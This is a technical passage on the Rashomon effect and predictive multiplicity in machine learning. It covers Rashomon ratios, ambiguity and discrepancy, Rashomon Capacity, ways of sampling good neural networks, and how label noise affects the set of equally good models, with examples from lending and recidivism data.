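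The corner, or *Rashomon elbow*, is the class with the highest ratio among those whose training error is close to the lowest. It has been proposed as a way to choose how complex a model should be without setting aside validation data. On a data set called Column 2C, trees of depth four or more overfitted. On other data sets, all depths did about equally well on new data, or all did badly, so choosing the elbow did no harm. Semenova and colleagues report that the elbow never did worse than the other choices.

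The ratio seems to add little to the elbow rule, though the rule itself may be sensible. Each extra level of a tree doubles the number of leaves and squares the number of ways to label them, but few of the new labellings fit the data, so the ratio is almost certain to fall once deeper trees stop reducing the error. The elbow is then roughly the simplest class that reaches the lowest training error, and an analyst can find that class without computing the ratio. Semenova and colleagues recommend doing this when the ratio is hard to compute.

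The regression curves are weaker evidence because they compare volumes in spaces of different dimension. With three features, a polynomial of degree one has 4 weights and one of degree eight has 165. Expressing every weight in units ten times smaller would multiply the first volume by 10⁴ and the second by 10¹⁶⁵, so a change of units could turn a steep fall in volume into a rise.

### Changed coordinates and identical predictions

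The same problem can arise within a single class. Suppose the bank scales incomes from 0 to 1 and approves everyone whose income is above a threshold t. Every past defaulter had an income below 0.1, and everyone who repaid had an income above 0.3. Any threshold between these values makes no errors, so with ε = 0 and a uniform prior on t, the Rashomon ratio is 0.2. If a programmer instead stores the threshold as s = t², the same good models run from s = 0.01 to s = 0.09. A uniform prior on s then gives a ratio of 0.08, even though the models and the data haven't changed.

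Converting the prior on t properly into a prior on s would restore the ratio of 0.2. The difficulty is therefore choosing the prior, and specifying a uniform one is not enough because uniformity depends on the coordinates. Semenova and colleagues recommend coordinates in which models with similar weights make similar predictions. Such coordinates are hard to find for neural networks. In many networks, for example, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. The learning coefficient λ avoids this problem because any smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches small regions by a limited factor, which changes the constant c but not the exponent.

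Another objection is that the models in a large set may all agree on the existing data. All the thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 give the same decision for every past applicant, though they would give different decisions for a new applicant with an income of 0.2. If the gap in past incomes ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio would be 0.8 and the good models would still agree on every record. Semenova and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that the ratios of two data sets can differ by almost 1 even when all good models agree on every record in both.

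In response, Semenova and colleagues define a *pattern Rashomon ratio*. A pattern is the list of a model's predictions on the training records. The pattern ratio is the number of different patterns that good models produce, divided by the number that all models in the class produce. With 1,000 past applicants who all have different incomes, the threshold rule can produce 1,001 patterns, one of which has no errors. The pattern ratio is 1/1,001 whether the gap is narrow or wide, and whether the programmer stores t or s.

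The pattern ratio becomes uninformative for very flexible model classes. If the models can produce every possible pattern, as a network that can memorise its data does, the ratio is the share of all patterns with at most εn errors. Semenova and colleagues show that this share depends only on ε and n. For 100 records and ε of 5 percentage points, it is about 6 × 10⁻²³. The pattern ratio also ignores how far apart the patterns are. A good model that changes the decision for one applicant adds as much to the ratio as one that changes the decisions for ninety.

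## Predictive multiplicity: how far equally good models disagree

To measure disagreement directly, the bank can count the decisions that would change if it used a different model from the Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues count them in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of applicants whose decision at least one good model would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that would change if the bank replaced its model with one other good model. In symbols,

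Amb(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max_f 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Disc(ε) = max_f (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)],

where f₀ is the baseline, the maximum runs over all models f in S(ε), and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes inside or outside the sum. Ambiguity can use a different model for each applicant, while all the changes in discrepancy have to come from one model, so ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy.

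Ambiguity is the relevant measure for an applicant who wants to know whether her refusal depended on the choice of model, and discrepancy for a bank that is about to switch models and wants to know how many customers it might treat differently.

The earlier 100-point example, in which four linear classifiers tie for best, shows how large both can be. Each row of the table covers 25 points.

| Features present | True label | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
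|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | − | − | − | − | + |
| Second only | + | + | + | − | + |
| First only | + | + | − | + | + |
| Both | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four classifiers gets one row wrong, so all are equally accurate. With f₀ as the baseline and ε = 0, each competitor corrects f₀'s 25 errors in the last row and makes 25 new ones in another row. It disagrees with f₀ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. For every point, at least one of the three competitors reverses f₀'s prediction, so ambiguity is 100%.

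### Why accurate models cannot disagree much

Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε:

Disc(ε) ≤ 2R̂(f₀) + ε.

They use the triangle inequality, but simple counting also works. If there are only two possible labels and two models disagree about a point, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding up the errors of both models counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice, so

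share of disagreements = R̂(f₀) + R̂(f) − 2 · (share that both get wrong).

The last term can only lower the total. Since f is in the Rashomon set, R̂(f) is at most R̂(f₀) + ε, and the bound follows. In the 100-point example the bound is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, and the classifiers reach it because no two of them misclassify the same point. For the bank, with a baseline error of 9% and ε at 1 percentage point, no good model can change more than 19% of the decisions.

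If the baseline makes almost no errors, discrepancy cannot be much larger than ε, but ambiguity can. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes a data set of 1,000 points with ε at 0.001, which allows one error. Suppose the hypothesis class is so flexible that, for every point, it contains a model that gets only that point wrong. Discrepancy from a perfect baseline is then 0.1%, but ambiguity is 100%, because each of 1,000 models changes a different prediction. More generally, the number of competing models needed to produce all the conflicts is at least ambiguity divided by discrepancy.

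If a network can memorise any set of labels, its ambiguity on the training data is 100% as soon as ε allows a single error, whatever the data are, so the figure is uninformative. The bound also covers only the records that define the Rashomon set. Such a network could fit every training record and still make any predictions on a test set of new applicants, so both measures would be 100% on that test set over the full Rashomon set. For large networks, researchers therefore usually estimate disagreement among the models that training produces.

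### Finding the worst case by integer programming

Marx and colleagues compute both measures exactly for linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. To find the discrepancy, they search for weights whose predictions differ from the baseline's on as many records as possible without making too many errors. They give each record a variable aᵢ, which is 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline on that record and 0 if not, and minimise the sum of these variables. Because each aᵢ must be a whole number, this is an integer program.

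One constraint ties each variable to the weights:

M · aᵢ ≥ γ + f₀(xᵢ) · (w·xᵢ),

where M is a large number and γ a very small positive one. If the new classifier agrees with the baseline, f₀(xᵢ) and w·xᵢ have the same sign, the right side is positive, and aᵢ has to be 1. If they clearly disagree, the right side is zero or less and aᵢ can be 0. Another constraint keeps the classifier in the Rashomon set:

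(1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ · f₀(xᵢ) · (1 − aᵢ) ≤ ε.

Only changed predictions count in this sum. Each change adds an error if the baseline was right and removes one if the baseline was wrong. In the 100-point example, switching from f₀ to f₁ adds 25 errors and removes 25, so the sum is zero and the switch is allowed even with ε = 0.

Computing ambiguity requires solving a separate optimization problem for every record. Each problem finds the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline on that record, and the record is ambiguous if this classifier's error rate is within ε of the baseline's. The search does not use ε, so the same results can be used for every value of ε. Computing discrepancy requires a new search for each value, though starting from the previous solution helps the solver.

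The solver divides the possible solutions into groups and discards a group once it can show that nothing in it is better than the best solution so far. Its answer is provably optimal if it finishes, and it still returns an upper and a lower limit on the optimal value if time runs out. Marx and colleagues allowed six hours for each measure on each data set.

### Predictions of reoffending

Marx and colleagues applied the method to eight data sets on people in the US criminal justice system, with between 5,380 and 114,522 records each. Most of the tasks were to predict whether someone would be arrested again. The best linear classifiers were wrong on 31% to 38% of the training records, so the bound allowed a lot of disagreement. With ε at 1 percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

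On the COMPAS data for rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The baseline had a training error of 32.7%, so discrepancy could have been as high as 66.4%. It was only about a quarter of that because the baseline and the competing model that differs most from it make many of the same errors. By the formula above, both misclassify about 25% of the people in the training data. Banerjee and colleagues warn that models that agree may all be wrong, and these two are both wrong about more people than they disagree about.

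The competitor that changes 17% of the predictions would be hard to reject on accuracy. Its test error was 34.5%, against 33.4% for the baseline, which means it misclassified about 12 more people in a test set of roughly 1,076. Marx and colleagues also show a classifier that has the same training and test error as the baseline to one decimal place, but predicts the opposite for one person whom the baseline predicted would be arrested again.

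Ambiguity differed by race, which an average over all defendants would hide. On the COMPAS data for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. An African-American defendant was about twice as likely as a white defendant to have a prediction that depended on the choice among nearly equal models.

These percentages are worst cases. A person counts as ambiguous if even one good classifier contradicts the baseline, however many others agree with the baseline. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the same rearrest data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The exact figures measure how far the choice of model could affect people, while these lower figures are closer to what an analyst using standard software would see.

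A more recent paper, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), reaches a milder conclusion. It studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built a data set of 17,542 releases and searched for scoring systems that add whole-number points for each risk factor. They required every risk factor to raise the score or leave it unchanged, and kept models with small differences in error rates between demographic groups. With ε at 1 percentage point, the search produced 78 models. Two of these models drawn at random agreed on 91% of the 1,881 people in the test set, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

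To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average agreement that K models can have. If r of them misjudge a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person. The average number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the data, which gives

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − φ(1 − φ)] / [K(K − 1)/2],

where μ is the average number of models that misjudge a person and φ is the fractional part of μ. In the 100-point example, K is 4 and exactly one model misjudges each point, so three of the six pairs disagree and the minimum is 50%, which is also the actual agreement. For 78 models that are wrong on about 35% of the test set, roughly the error rate of Singh and Castillo's scoring systems before they searched for smaller group differences, the minimum would be about 54%. The observed 91% is far above it. The models also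 used very different weights, so they reached mostly the same predictions by different rules. Most of the conflicts concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo conclude that many good models can exist without severe predictive multiplicity. Their results support this for the average pair of models, which disagrees on only 9% of people. But if all 78 models agree on nearly 70% of the test set, then for each person in the remaining 30% or so, at least two models disagree. This share is the pool's ambiguity, whichever model is the baseline, and it isn't far below the 44% on the COMPAS data. The ambiguity of the full Rashomon set could be higher, because a pool of models can miss most of the conflicts, as the 1,100 logistic regressions did. It could also be lower than on COMPAS, because the extra requirements exclude many models. Singh and Castillo leave this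 question open because answering it would take a separate search for each person.

### Disagreement about probabilities

Many models return a probability instead of a yes or no. A bank might approve a loan at any risk below 50% but charge a higher interest rate as the risk rises. Ambiguity and discrepancy, as defined so far, depend only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. They count two models as conflicting if one puts the risk at 49% and the other at 51%, although the models nearly agree, and they miss large differences between probabilities on the same side. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions on a set of 400 points and have almost the same log loss, 0.41 and 0.42. For one of those points, the first model gives a risk of 9.3% and the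 second a risk of 40.0%.

The *viable prediction range* for an applicant runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set assigns her. To find the upper end, Watson-Daniels and colleagues require her risk to be at least some value, such as 30%, and refit the model under that constraint. If the lowest possible loss is still within ε of the baseline's, the range reaches at least 30%, and they try a higher value. For logistic regression, each refit is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a solver can find it.

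Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that good models may not give every value inside the range. Two good decision trees might give an applicant risks of 10% and 60%, while no good tree gives a risk in between. This cannot happen in logistic regression if log loss defines the set, because the set of good weights is then convex. The analyst can move gradually from one good model to another without leaving the set, and the applicant's risk passes through every value between the two models' predictions.

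Watson-Daniels and colleagues also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to probabilities by counting a prediction as conflicting if it differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount. The table gives their results for logistic regression with ε at 0.01 in log loss and a minimum difference of 20 percentage points.

| Data | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
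| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnea data show the pattern of Hsu and Calmon's 1,000-point example in real patients. For 95.8% of patients, some good model would change the predicted risk by 20 points or more, but no single good model would do so for more than 1.2% of all patients. Producing all the conflicts would take about 80 different models. A clinic could switch models with little effect on its patients as a group, but it would have little reason to trust the exact risk that either model gave an individual. If the clinic withheld every conflicting prediction, it would leave almost all of its patients without a prediction.

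On the rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African-Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Marx and colleagues had instead found much higher ambiguity for African-Americans than for white people, but they studied a different outcome and used yes-or-no predictions. Together, the two studies suggest that multiplicity often affects groups unequally, but we can't tell from one data set which group it will affect most in another.

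A fixed minimum difference can miss large relative changes in risk. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, a fifteenfold increase in an applicant's risk, from 1% to 15%, would not count as a conflict. The measure also registers conflicts more easily near the middle of the scale. Logistic regression works with log-odds, and moving a risk from 5% to 25% takes more than twice as large a change in log-odds as moving it from 50% to 70%. This probably explains some of the high ambiguity that Watson-Daniels and colleagues found among people with a baseline risk near 50%.

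### Rashomon Capacity

Hsu and Calmon propose a measure that needs no minimum difference and works with more than two classes. They first list the properties that a measure of disagreement about one input should have when there are c classes. It should equal 1 only if all good models give the same probabilities, and c only if, for every class, some good model gives that class probability 1. Otherwise it should lie between 1 and c, and adding models to the set should never lower it.

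Their measure, *Rashomon Capacity*, meets these conditions. It is 2 to the power C(x), where

C(x) = max_P min_q Σ_f P(f) · KL(f(x) ‖ q).

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that model f gives the classes, P assigns a weight to each good model, and q is a central list of probabilities. KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ · log₂(pₖ/qₖ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from q. For given weights, the best q is the weighted average of the models' predictions, and the sum is the average distance from it. C(x) is the largest such average over all choices of weights, which in information theory is the capacity of a communication channel. If someone secretly picks a good model and draws a class from its probabilities, C(x) is the most that someone else can learn from the class, on average and in bits, about which model was picked.

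A larger Rashomon set can have a lower capacity than a smaller one. In an example from Hsu and Calmon, the three models in one set estimate the probability of a class at 45%, 50% and 60%, while the two models in another estimate it at 85% and 10%. The formula gives a capacity of 1.01 for the first set and 1.37 for the second.

The same difference in risk gives a higher capacity near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the scale. Risks of 1% and 15% give 1.04, while 43% and 57% give 1.01. But capacity values are hard to interpret. The two models that gave the same point risks of 9.3% and 40.0% have a capacity of only 1.07, although a lender would treat those risks very differently. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that large differences can produce small values, and suggest that anything above 1.1 may already be significant. Their numerical guide understates the problem because its values are too high.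 They give 1.3 for probabilities of 10% and 50%, and say that capacity exceeds 1.8 once the difference is above 70 percentage points. By their own formula, 10% and 50% give 1.11, and a difference of 70 points gives between 1.3 and 1.4.

For any one input, c or fewer models are enough to reach the capacity, even if the Rashomon set is infinite. At the maximum, all the models with positive weight are equally far from q, and q is a weighted average of their predictions. The c probabilities add up to 1, so only c − 1 can vary freely. By Carathéodory's theorem, q is therefore also a weighted average of the predictions of c or fewer of those models. Since they are all the same distance from q, the average distance does not change.

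For a yes-or-no outcome, the two models at the ends of the viable prediction range are therefore enough to reach the Rashomon Capacity. Capacity is then another way to express the width and position of that range, and the range is easier to explain to an applicant. With ten classes there is no single range, so capacity is more useful. In either case, the models that reach it usually differ from one input to the next. For 1,000 loan applicants, the bank might need up to 2,000 models, and the capacities would not show how many applicants any one of those models would affect, which only discrepancy measures.

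## Estimating disagreement when the models cannot be enumerated

An exact search works for linear classifiers because their score w·x is a weighted sum, so each record adds one linear constraint. The solver needs this linearity to discard whole groups of solutions at once. In a neural network, the weights of one layer multiply the previous layer's outputs, so the constraints are not linear.

The refitting method for logistic regression also fails for neural networks, because it needs a loss with no misleading local minima. Hsu and Calmon point out that the number of local minima in a network can grow exponentially with the number of weights. If the bank refits a network and cannot raise an applicant's predicted risk to 30% within the tolerance, a better search might still succeed. Random draws don't help either, because Hsu and Calmon's estimates of the Rashomon ratio were almost all zero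 for networks with millions of weights.

Researchers therefore collect some good networks and compute the measures on those. Ambiguity, discrepancy, the width of the viable prediction range and Rashomon Capacity are all maxima over the Rashomon set, so leaving models out cannot raise them, and each estimate is a lower bound. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu et al., 2024) wrongly makes the same claim for the variance of the predicted probabilities and for the chance that two random models disagree. Those two measures are averages, and the sample overstates both if half of the collected networks reject an applicant but only 1% of all good networks do.

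### Retraining with new seeds

The simplest way to collect networks is to train again with a new seed, keep the result if its loss is within ε of the reference model's, and repeat. Each attempt requires a full training run. The table gives the average time per model that Hsu and colleagues measured for retraining and for two alternatives. They trained the small network, which has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, on 489 credit applications. They trained ResNet50, a much larger network, to sort small photographs into 100 categories.

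| Method | Small network | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.51 seconds | 66 minutes |
| Weight perturbation | 10.2 seconds | not run |
| Gaussian dropout | 0.002 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

At this speed, 100 retrained copies of ResNet50 take more than four and a half days.

Many retrained models may also miss the tolerance. With ε set at 0.004 in loss, only 2.7% of the retrained credit networks qualified, compared with 81% on a larger data set about incomes. These shares probably make retraining look worse than it is, because Hsu and colleagues trained the reference network on the credit data for 100 passes through the records but stopped the retrained ones after 35 to 60 to obtain a range of losses. Some of the rejected networks may have qualified with more training.

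Retraining can find good networks in separate regions of weight space, which the other two methods cannot easily do. But it finds only the networks that the training procedure tends to produce.

### Pushing one prediction as far as ε allows

Hsu and Calmon search directly for extreme predictions with a method called *adversarial weight perturbation*. They start from a trained network and choose one person and one possible outcome. They then change the weights in small steps to raise the probability the network assigns to that outcome for that person. After each step they compute the average loss over the data, and they stop once it passes the limit. Running this once to raise a loan applicant's predicted risk and once to lower it gives an estimate of her viable prediction range.

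In tests, this method gave higher values of Rashomon Capacity than training 100 networks from different seeds did. This is unsurprising, since new seeds vary an applicant's predictions only by chance.

This method requires one run for every combination of person and outcome. For 10,000 applicants, the bank would need 20,000 runs, which would take more than two days at the speed in the table. Hsu and colleagues did not attempt it on their two largest tabular data sets, which each have more than 20,000 training records.

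The method also follows the gradient from a single starting network, so it can miss a network elsewhere that makes a more extreme prediction. Because it searches for one person at a time, it doesn't directly measure discrepancy, which depends on how many decisions a single network changes. It may also find networks that ordinary training would never produce. This matters because an applicant has a stronger complaint if retraining with a new random seed would have reversed her refusal than if only a deliberate search could find a network that reverses it.

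### Sampling with dropout

*Dropout* usually means switching off random units of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Hsu and colleagues apply it to a network that is already trained. The Bernoulli version deletes each unit with a small probability p, and the Gaussian version multiplies each unit by a random number with mean 1 and variance α. Each draw gives a new network without further training, and they keep those whose loss is within the tolerance.

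The check on the loss is essential. Earlier researchers used dropout to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and they counted every draw, whatever its loss. On the credit data, with p at 4%, skipping the check made the variance of the scores 18 times as large.

The least-squares case shows how much noise the tolerance allows. If the features are uncorrelated and rescaled to variance 1, the rise in risk equals the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Gaussian dropout changes each weight ŵⱼ by a random amount with variance αŵⱼ², so the average rise is α‖ŵ‖², where ‖ŵ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A quantity that is never negative can exceed k times its average at most 1/k of the time. Therefore

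P(the new model is in S(ε)) ≥ 1 − α‖ŵ‖²/ε.

When income and job tenure each have a weight of 0.4, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.01, at least 84% of the draws are good models. Hsu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for ridge regression and a much looser bound for networks with several layers.

However, dropout can stay inside the set and still explore only a small part of it. Suppose the correlation between income and tenure is 0.99. The Rashomon set is then the thin ellipse described earlier, which extends 0.10 from the best model in one direction and 1.41 in the other. If the random multipliers have a standard deviation of 12.5%, each weight moves by about 0.05, and about 95% of the draws stay in the set. But almost all of them lie within 0.15 of the starting model, even in the long direction. The model that uses tenure alone is also in the set, 0.57 away. Dropout would practically never produce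 it, although it is the kind of model that would treat the farming district differently. More noise would produce models further away, but most draws would then fall outside the set in its narrow direction.

In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with small networks on six tabular data sets, dropout mostly revealed more disagreement than retraining at the same ε. Weight perturbation revealed more than either where they tested it. With two large image networks, retraining revealed more than dropout, because new seeds led to separate local minima while dropout stayed near one.

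Combining the two methods recovers some of what dropout misses. Hsu and colleagues compared two collections of 100 image networks, one made by dropout from a single trained network and the other by dropout from five trained networks, with 20 from each. The viable prediction range reached 50 percentage points for about 20% of the images with the first collection and about 50% with the second. Combining the methods seems a sensible compromise if the bank can train five networks but not a hundred.

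Dropout and weight perturbation require access to the weights, so a customer who can only send inputs to a company's model cannot use either.

### When a small sample is enough

A few hundred models may not be enough for the bank. Marx and colleagues fit 1,100 logistic regressions and found less than a quarter of the ambiguity that exact search found on the same data.

The number 1,100 is misleading, because Marx and colleagues fitted all of these models to the same records and varied only the strength of two penalties on the weights. The data have 18 features, so good linear classifiers can differ in many directions, but these models varied along only two. New random seeds would have added nothing, since logistic regression with a given penalty normally has a single best solution. The two measurements also used different baselines, the model with the lowest cross-validated error for the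 sample and the classifier with the lowest training error for the exact search.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, are more optimistic about small samples. They read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as on average, and they want a measure that any provider could compute. Their *conflict ratio* for a person is the share of good models that disagree with the majority's prediction. If 60 of 200 models would refuse an applicant and the rest would approve her, her conflict ratio is 30%. They also count how many people have a ratio above some threshold δ. When δ is zero, this count is the ordinary ambiguity of the sample.

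The test of the approach used artificial data with a known conflict ratio. Half of the points lie in two clearly separated groups, where good models should agree. The other half lie in a region where both labels are equally common, so any prediction there has a 50% chance of being right, and the true conflict ratio is 50%. The models were decision trees with varying depths, splitting rules and seeds, and those within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy were kept.

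Estimates of the conflict from 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 points were much too low. Estimates from only 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn at random with replacement from those 8,000, were close to the true values and fell visibly short only at high values of δ. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because even if each tree were equally likely to make either prediction, the less common prediction would average about 47% of the 200 trees, not 50%.

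The same pattern held when survey data were used to predict whether people were employed. Among pools of 253 trees, the one trained on a single fixed sample revealed the least conflict. Resampling the records, adding slight noise to the features and drawing new samples all revealed more, and these methods largely identified the same people as having conflicting predictions. Leaving out one of the 13 features at random worked less well.

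These results are compatible with those of Marx and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Ambiguity over the full Rashomon set depends on whether any good model reverses a prediction, while the conflict ratio measures how often models from a given training process do so. Deep trees are so flexible that the full set's ambiguity on the artificial data can reach about 100%, while Frohnapfel and colleagues treat 50% as the true value.

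The choice of model and the source of variation also made disagreement easier to find in the smaller sample. Breiman found that decision trees change a lot when the training records change, so resampling quickly produces trees that disagree. Linear models are usually steadier, and Marx and colleagues did not resample their data. The tolerance was also wider for the smaller sample, at 10 percentage points compared with 1.

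If a share q of training runs would reverse a decision, the chance that none of m independent runs reverses it is (1 − q)ᵐ. With 200 runs, a reversal that occurs in 10% of runs is almost certain to appear. One that occurs in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of being missed, and one that occurs in 0.1% of runs has an 82% chance. A few hundred varied models are therefore enough to find the applicants whose decisions often change, which is what Frohnapfel and colleagues need, but not to find everyone whom some good model would treat differently.

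Hsu and Calmon give a different kind of evidence for using small sets of models. They trained 163 networks on the COMPAS data and picked 10 that reproduced most of the variation in scores. Because they had to train all 163 before choosing the 10, this makes disagreement easier to report but doesn't reduce the computation needed to find it.

### Which random choices cause the disagreement

A new seed usually changes several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the units that dropout switches off during training. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and further pools in which all three did. They trained simple networks on three tabular data sets and ResNet-20 networks on two image data sets.

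The number of networks that meet the accuracy tolerance is a poor guide to how much their predictions disagree. Varying the starting weights often spread the networks' accuracies more widely than varying the order of the examples or the dropout, so fewer networks were close enough to the best to count as good. These smaller sets still often had higher ambiguity, even though adding networks to a set cannot lower its ambiguity.

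Apicella and colleagues also used four methods of scoring features to compare which features mattered to networks that gave the same prediction for the same input. On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest of their most important features. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

This may matter for language models, which developers often *fine-tune*, or train further, for a particular task. Fine-tuning runs normally start from the same pretrained weights, so a new seed changes little besides the order of the examples, the dropout and any newly added layer. If starting weights matter as much as they did in these experiments, fine-tuned copies should disagree less than networks trained from scratch. This is a guess, since Apicella and colleagues did not test language models. Changing the training settings as well may bring out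 more differences. Apicella and colleagues cite Bogaert and colleagues (2024), who found that language models with similar performance but different settings can give substantially different explanations for the same input.

### When every sampled model agrees

A single network within the tolerance that reverses a refusal proves disagreement, whether it came from a new seed, a perturbation or dropout. Agreement among the sampled networks is much weaker evidence that no such network exists. If 200 independent training runs all refuse an applicant, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of such runs would approve her. This limit applies only to the procedure the bank sampled, with its particular data, settings and sources of randomness, and not to good models that the procedure never produces. Marx and colleagues therefore accept such samples for detecting predictive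 multiplicity, but advise against using them to certify that there is none.

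## What makes a Rashomon set large

Some data sets have far larger Rashomon sets than others, as the counts of good decision trees showed. The most developed explanation is noise in the outcomes, but the features, the sample and the model class also matter. A larger set does not always mean more conflicting predictions, because the extra models may agree with the others.

### Noise in the labels

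Two loan applicants with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them later falls ill. Researchers call this kind of randomness, together with clerical errors, *label noise*. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy. The paper argues that noise leads to a large Rashomon ratio in four steps. Noise makes the loss more variable, which makes models do worse on new data. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, which has a larger ratio.

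To see the first step, suppose chance flips each label with probability η, which is below ½. Let R(f) be a model's error rate over the whole training distribution. A flip makes a right prediction wrong and a wrong one right, so the error rate on the noisy labels is

R_η(f) = (1 − 2η) · R(f) + η.

The loss on one record is either 1 or 0, so its variance is R_η(f) · (1 − R_η(f)), which rises as the error rate approaches ½. If the bank's model has a 9% error rate and η is 10%, the error rate rises to 17.2% and the variance from 0.08 to 0.14. Semenova and colleagues prove similar results for noise that affects some people more than others, and for two groups of data points that move closer together.

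The second step is a bound on how far a model's true error can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − α, every model whose true error is within ε of the best satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) · ln(N/α) + √( (2σ²/n) · ln(N/α) ),

where N is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them. Suppose the bank has 10,000 records and a million such models, with ε at 1 percentage point and α at 5%. Flipping 10% of the labels then raises the bound from about 1.9 to 2.3 percentage points. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the actual gap is larger, and Semenova and colleagues offer the bound only as motivation. Their experiments are better evidence. On four data sets, adding label noise widened the gap between the training and held-out accuracy of trees of a fixed depth. Cross-validation then favoured shallower trees, which is the third step.

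The fourth step uses the fact that the number of ways to label a tree's leaves grows rapidly with the tree's depth. Semenova and colleagues assume that every leaf of a good tree classifies at least εn more records correctly than incorrectly. Reversing any leaf's label then takes the tree out of the Rashomon set, so at most one labelling of each tree is good. They also assume that some features are so poor that no tree built only from them is good. From these assumptions and a limit on the number of features, they conclude that the ratio falls with each extra level.

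The proof has a gap: it counts every correctly labelled tree with at least one useful feature as good, but the assumptions do not guarantee this. The assumption about leaves also fails for deep trees. At an error rate of 9%, correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 82% of the records, so with ε at 1 percentage point, at most 82 leaves can have the required surplus. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves. Still, on the 19 data sets that Semenova and colleagues measured, the ratio fell as the class became more complex, so the conclusion seems sound in practice.

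This chain explains why good models make up a larger share of the class the analyst ends up with, but it does not show that there are more of them, since the simpler class is also much smaller. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats the simpler models as representatives of the original class, so that many good simple models indicate a large Rashomon set in that class too. This works if the simple models perform about as well as the best complex one. They may do so on new data, but a deep tree can fit the training records so closely that the simple models fall outside a Rashomon set defined by training error.

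### What noise does when the class stays the same

The formula for R_η also gives a more direct explanation, which does not require the analyst to do anything. Subtracting it for two models gives

R_η(f) − R_η(g) = (1 − 2η) · (R(f) − R(g)).

Flipping labels at random shrinks every gap in error between models by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. With 10% of labels flipped, a tolerance ε of 1 percentage point admits every model that was within 1.25 points of the best without noise. With 25% flipped, it admits every model that was within 2 points. The new set contains the old one and the best model is still the best, so neither ambiguity nor discrepancy over the training distribution can fall. If the analyst sets ε as a percentage of the best model's loss, the set grows even more, because that loss has risen.

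Uneven label noise can instead make the set smaller. Suppose one model errs only on salaried applicants and another only on self-employed ones, and each is wrong about 5% of all applicants. If noise then flips a random quarter of the self-employed applicants' labels, each of the second model's original errors adds only half as much to its expected loss as before. The models' error rates, which were equal, now differ by 2.5 percentage points, so the first model falls outside the set at a tolerance of 1 point. The variance of the loss still rises for both models, so a rise in variance alone does not guarantee a larger set.

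To measure the disagreement, Semenova and colleagues introduce *pattern diversity*, the average share of training records on which two patterns, or lists of predictions, from the Rashomon set differ:

div = (1/(n·P²)) · Σⱼ Σₖ H(pⱼ, pₖ) = (2/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

P is the number of distinct patterns, H counts the records on which two patterns differ, and aᵢ is the share of patterns that classify record i correctly. A record adds most to the diversity when half of the patterns classify it correctly. In the 100-point example with four tied linear classifiers, for each point, three of the four are right, so the diversity is 2 · ¾ · ¼, or 37.5%. This is lower than the 50% of points on which any two different classifiers disagree, because the average also includes each pattern paired with itself. A pattern counts once however many models produce it, so the measure can differ from the disagreement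 between two models drawn at random.

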